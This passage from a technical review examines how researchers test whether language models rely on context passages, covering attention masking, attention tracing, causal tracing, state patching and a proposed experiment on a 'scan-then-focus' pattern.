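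Parametric knowledge can hide dependence in the same way, so deletion works best with a counterfactual context. Deletion can also break the remaining text, for example by leaving the pronoun "he" with no one to refer to.

### Masking attention to a passage

Attention masking leaves the passage in the prompt but stops other tokens from attending to it. Before softmax, the researcher adds a large negative number to the attention scores for the passage's tokens, which makes their weights zero and scales up the rest. The mask has to cover every later token at every layer. If it covers only the final prompt token, the question's tokens can still attend to the passage, and the final token can get the passage's information from them.

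Masking keeps every token in its position, so it avoids the shift that deletion causes. It can still have side effects, since hiding randomly chosen text sometimes changes the answer too. Another option is to overwrite the passage with filler of the same length. Results from the two methods usually agree, but the model can attend to the filler, which may affect its answer.

In *Learning What Matters*, Allchin (2026) used masking to check attention against evidence known in advance. Some systems save computation by training a small *selector* to copy a model's attention and keep only the parts of a long context that the model seems to need. This works only if attention falls on what the answer depends on.

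Allchin trained six-layer transformers with 10.7 million parameters to look up facts. Each context had 32 blocks, and each block held one record that stored a value under a key. The query contained a key, and the model had to predict its value. Allchin constructed the contexts and so knew which records determined each answer.

When only one record mattered, the right block received the most attention at the answer position in 99% of solved cases. Masking that block changed the answer in 98% of cases, while masking another block at random never did. In some pretrained models that Allchin tested on conflicting facts, masking a random record also changed answers, including 29% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's correct answers and 5% of Gemma-2-9B's.

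### Attention to facts that are out of date

In another task, the context gave the same key several values, and only the last one was correct. Allchin took the smallest set of blocks that held 90% of the attention at the answer position. In all five trained models, this set included an obsolete record in every example. It contained 13 to 15 of the 32 blocks, while the masking tests identified only about 1.5 blocks of evidence on average.

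A set that large would often include an obsolete record by chance, about two thirds of the time if the context has two obsolete records, as in Allchin's training data. The result for just the three blocks with the most attention is stronger evidence, because they included an obsolete record in 70 to 99% of examples, while the correct block plus two random ones would include one in about 13%. Allchin's explanation is that attention retrieves everything that matches the key, and later layers determine which value is current.

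The same thing happens in larger models, but less clearly. Allchin gave pretrained models 16 sentences such as "The code for NARO is 4821", including two obsolete versions of the fact in question. The table covers the three models that answered nearly every question correctly. It leaves out examples where an obsolete record came first in the prompt and so received the attention sink.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers where an obsolete record got more attention than the current one |
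|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 29% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 100% | 65% |

Attention in both Qwen models somewhat favours the current record. If attention ranked the three versions at random, at least one of the two obsolete records would beat the current one 67% of the time, and both models are below that. Allchin's summary of the pretrained results, that attention prefers obsolete records to current ones, is therefore too strong. Still, anyone who took the most attended version as the model's source would often be wrong, even when the model was right.

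Gemma-2-9B answered 56% of these questions correctly. When a selector trained on the known evidence kept two records and masked the rest, accuracy rose to at least 98%. Attention to obsolete text can therefore reduce accuracy in one model but not in another.

### When attention misses a necessary record

Allchin's multi-hop task requires three linked records. For the query "river", the river record points to "forest", the forest record points to "harbour", and the harbour record holds the value. A selector had to choose three of the 32 blocks, and Allchin masked all the others throughout the run.

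| How Allchin chose the blocks | Accuracy across four models |
|---|---|
| No masking | 99% on average |
| Selector trained on the model's attention | 36% to 98% |
| Selector trained on causal evidence | 99% to 100% |
| At random | 4% |

The causal evidence here is the set of records known to determine the answer, which masking tests confirmed were sufficient. In the model where attention was the worst guide to this evidence, the selector trained on attention always kept the river and harbour records and never the middle one, the forest record. The model had already followed the pointers in earlier layers and at earlier tokens, so the answer position no longer needed to attend to that record. All four models in the comparison solved the task almost perfectly, so their accuracy did not reveal that attention was a poor guide in some of them. A fifth model was excluded because it failed to learn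 the task.

The attention at the answer position accurately reflected what that position needed. When Allchin let the model process the whole context normally and restricted only what the answer position could attend to, accuracy was 96 to 100%. The low scores arose because the mask also hid the middle record from earlier tokens that needed it. Context Attention Gain also misses what earlier tokens need, because it uses only the final prompt token.

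How a model learned the task also matters. In a harder version, Allchin shuffled the records and added decoy chains, so the model had to follow the real chain. A selector trained on that model's attention reached 97%.

### Following attention backwards

Allchin could recover the missing record without masking, by tracing attention back from the answer through the layers. The trace starts with a score of 1 at the answer position and 0 everywhere else. From the last layer to the first, it updates the score of every token $j$:

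$$r_j \leftarrow \max\Big(r_j,\; \max_i\, r_i\, A^{(\ell)}_{ij}\Big),$$

where $A^{(\ell)}_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives token $j$ at layer $\ell$, averaged over heads. Suppose the answer position gives 0.6 of its attention to the harbour record at layer 6, and a token in that record gave 0.7 to the forest record at layer 4. The forest record gets a score of 0.42, even if the answer position barely attends to it directly.

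Using the three blocks with the highest scores gave 90 to 99% accuracy. Ranking blocks by attention at the answer position, taking the strongest head for each, gave 41 to 87%. A selector trained on the trace reached 98 to 99%. The trace works here because the small models passed the information along a path of strong attention weights. It also needs only one run per example, while masking needs one per block.

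The trace still selects obsolete facts. Its top three blocks included an obsolete record in 91 to 100% of examples, more often than attention at the answer position did. The trace finds paths along which information could have reached the answer, but it doesn't show whether a later layer discarded that information.

The trace also failed on a two-hop task with pretrained models. Two Qwen models and Yi-1.5-9B solved 81 to 95% of the questions, but the trace identified both necessary records in at most 10% of the solved cases. When given only the two records the trace chose, the models answered 33 to 67% of those questions correctly, compared with 100% when given the right pair. Averaging over heads was part of the problem, since a single head, chosen on separate examples, identified both records in 39 to 71% of cases.

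The attention sink may also explain some of the failure. In Allchin's single-record tasks, the trace gave the Qwen models' first record the highest score in every training example. If the same happened here, the first record would always take one of the two places, and the trace could find the complete pair only when one of the pair came first. With 16 records in random order, that would happen in about 12.5% of cases, and the observed rates are all below that.

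### Redundant evidence and shortcuts

Masking, like deletion, has trouble with redundancy. When Allchin planted copies of the relevant record, masking any one of them no longer changed the answer. The alternative is to show the model each record alone and count every record that lets it answer correctly, which finds all the copies.

However, the test fails on chains. Given only the harbour record, a model often copies the only value in its context, although nothing links that value to "river". Allchin searched for the smallest sets of blocks that preserved the answer in the three-record task and found sets of about 1.5 blocks. These were enough to produce the correct answer but didn't show how the model normally finds it.

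Allchin combined the tests for necessity and sufficiency. The procedure masks each block and keeps those whose removal lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.25 nats. If no block meets that threshold, it looks for single blocks that are sufficient. On the mixture of small tasks, it recovered exactly the known evidence in 87% of examples. But when a context had two separate chains leading to the same answer, it found a complete chain in at most 6.7% of examples. No single record was necessary, because masking it left the other chain intact, and any record that was sufficient alone worked through the copying shortcut.

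Retrieved documents often repeat a fact, so a researcher should mask every statement of the fact at once before concluding that a model doesn't depend on it. Allchin tested masking on real text, using SQuAD passages with substitute answers, and it identified the annotated evidence sentence in 92% of examples. When the model could see only two of the 16 sentences, its accuracy was 47% if a selector trained on the masking results chose them and 35% if the selector was trained on attention. The model scored 64% with the full passage, so neither selector chose sentences well enough to replace the passage.

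### Masking only in chosen layers

To find out when a model uses a passage, researchers can mask attention to the passage at only some layers. If masking layers 1 to 8 changes the answer and masking layers 9 to 16 doesn't, the information needed for the answer moved out of the passage in the first eight layers. But masking only a few middle layers can miss a real dependence, because the model may read the passage at a later layer instead. Masking late layers can have no effect because other tokens already hold the information.

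Allchin's long-context tests show how much information the remaining tokens can hold about removed ones. Qwen2.5-7B had to follow a chain of variable assignments with only a tenth of the context blocks available. Accuracy was 85% when the other blocks were hidden throughout, and 100% when the model processed the full context before those blocks were removed. Allchin attributes the higher accuracy to fragments of the missing links in the remaining states.

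*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of multiple-choice questions about cause and effect in short texts. Each text has one question about what caused something or what resulted from it, one about the effect of a new action, and one about what would have happened if the past had been different. The researchers marked the evidence for each question, then masked attention in selected layers of Qwen3-4B so that the tokens of the answer options could not attend to that evidence.

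Masking layers 1 to 24 lowered accuracy on the first type of question from 82.7% to 57.9% but hardly changed it on the other two types. Masking from layer 25 to the end did not change accuracy on any type. Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers evidence only in the shallow layers, and that on the harder questions it relies instead on what it learned in training.

The first conclusion is reasonable for the option tokens. It fits Ok and Lee's finding that blocking the options' attention to the passage severely reduced accuracy. However, the "shallow" mask covers two thirds of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers, including all those that other researchers would call the middle. The final prompt token could still attend to the evidence at every layer, so the experiment doesn't rule out the late focus that Bai and colleagues measured at that token.

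The conclusion about harder questions is less certain. The question came between the text and the options, so its tokens could carry information from the evidence to the options. The mask would not affect a model that used this route. When Li, Huang and colleagues repeated the evidence as a separate part of the prompt, Qwen3-4B improved by 1 to 2 points on both harder types, so it made some use of the evidence.

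### Finding the heads and layers involved

Researchers can also switch off parts of the model. Li, Chen and colleagues first removed the most important sentence from the context and used the logit lens to measure how much the output of each head and feed-forward block changed. The heads that changed most were mainly in the higher layers, while the feed-forward blocks that changed most were mainly in the middle and higher layers. The lens is less reliable at early layers, which may explain part of this pattern.

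They then disabled the ten highest-ranked heads, which shifted the model's output by 2.23 on average, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The random sets varied by ±0.76, so some of them probably shifted the output as much as the selected heads did. A more detailed test on Qwen2-1.5B disabled every head and feed-forward block in turn, and those with higher scores generally mattered more for identifying the right sentence. This is better support for the ranking because it doesn't depend on a single group of heads.

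In Qwen2-7B, they also weakened the five highest-ranked heads and feed-forward blocks whenever these components moved the prediction away from the answer. The rate of answers that contradicted the evidence fell from 13.4% to 8.2%, while weakening random components lowered it only to 12.7%. The highest-ranked components evidently affect whether an answer follows the context. But a component that affects the answer doesn't necessarily retrieve the evidence, since it may only convert information that earlier layers retrieved. The same limit applies when Bai and colleagues mask experts.

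### Copying states between two runs

Suppose a researcher runs the Moon prompt once with "Paul" in the passage and once with "John", and both names are single tokens. The researcher saves the final prompt token's state after layer 12 in the "Paul" run. In the "John" run, they replace the same token's state after layer 12 with the saved one, then run the remaining layers. If the model now answers "Paul", the copied state was enough to determine the answer. Repeating this for other layers and tokens shows where the name has an effect.

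The two prompts should differ only in the name, because a state can also carry information about the wording of the answer. When copying a state changes the name in the answer, the test doesn't show how the name got into that state. The state may contain the name even if copying it leaves the answer unchanged, since later layers may read "John" again from the passage and override the copied name.

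*Causal tracing*, Meng and colleagues' 2022 version of this method, adds noise to the subject of a question and then restores one state from the clean run. The resulting rise in the answer's probability measures that state's effect. In *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024), Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues combined this kind of analysis with attention masking on LLaMA and Phi models. They found that, with a context in the prompt, little information reached the last token from the subject in the question, and more came from informative words in the context. They called this a "shortcut" and concluded that the models made minimal use of parametric memory. A related paper, *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), reports that the tests covered more than 1,200 known facts, with contexts that GPT-4 wrote.

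This was early causal evidence that models take answers from the context even when they can produce the answers without it. The small effect of the subject's state is hard to interpret, though, because the context can still supply the answer when noise disrupts that state. Suppose that without a context, noise lowers the answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.10 and restoring the state raises it to 0.60, an effect of 0.50. With a context that contains the answer, the noise might lower the probability only to 0.75. Restoring the state can then add little, even if the model would rely on it heavily without the context.

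### A proposed test of scan-then-focus

Nobody appears to have directly tested the stronger reading of the hypothesis, that the model's later focus on the evidence depends on its earlier broad scan. The design proposed below would test this using OLMoE and questions from NQ-Swap.

The researcher first uses separate prompts to choose a middle range of layers and a later one. For a model with 16 layers, these might be layers 5 to 8 and 11 to 14. Results from other models suggest that the change could come around this depth. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026), a study of models that read text from images, finds that evidence and other text get similar attention in roughly the first half of the layers, and evidence gets more in later layers.

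In the middle range, the researcher then stops every token after the passage from attending to the passage's non-evidence text. All the text is available again from layer 9. At layers 11 to 14, the researcher records the evidence share and the effective number of tokens, and at the output the gap between the context answer and the parametric one. Comparing these with a normal run of the same prompt gives four main outcomes:

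| Later focus on the evidence | Answer | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Worse | The broad stage contributes to both, as the hypothesis predicts |
| Weaker | Unchanged | The answer doesn't depend on the later focus, perhaps because other tokens already hold it |
| Unchanged | Worse | Middle layers take something useful from the other text, but don't use it to direct attention |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | These prompts don't require a broad scan in those layers |

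If the answer improves, the other text was probably a distraction, as it was for Gemma-2-9B.

A drawback of masking the non-evidence text is that the model has less searching to do, because only the evidence is left visible. The researcher should therefore also mask the whole passage in the same layers. If masking the whole passage weakens the model's later focus on the evidence but masking only the non-evidence text doesn't, the model needs to read the evidence early but doesn't need to read the rest of the passage.

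The mask also raises attention to the evidence, because softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. If a head gives 0.10 to the evidence, 0.40 to the rest of the passage and 0.50 to everything else, masking the rest of the passage raises the evidence to 0.17. Setting the masked weights to zero after softmax, without rescaling the others, keeps the evidence at 0.10. A result that appears with both methods is unlikely to come from the rescaling. To check whether masking itself does damage, the researcher can block an equal amount of attention to irrelevant text added before the passage.

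If both the focus and the answer get worse, one more run can test whether the worse focus caused the worse answer. The researcher keeps the middle-layer mask but replaces the attention weights at layers 11 to 14 with those from the normal run. If the correct answer returns, the scan helped by directing the later attention. If it doesn't, the scan probably helped in another way, such as by changing the states that the later heads use.

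Running every test on both the untuned and the router-tuned model would show whether tuning made the later focus depend more on the scan. For multi-hop questions, the evidence has to include every supporting sentence. Otherwise the mask would hide a fact that the answer needs, and the model would fail even if it never scanned the rest of the text.
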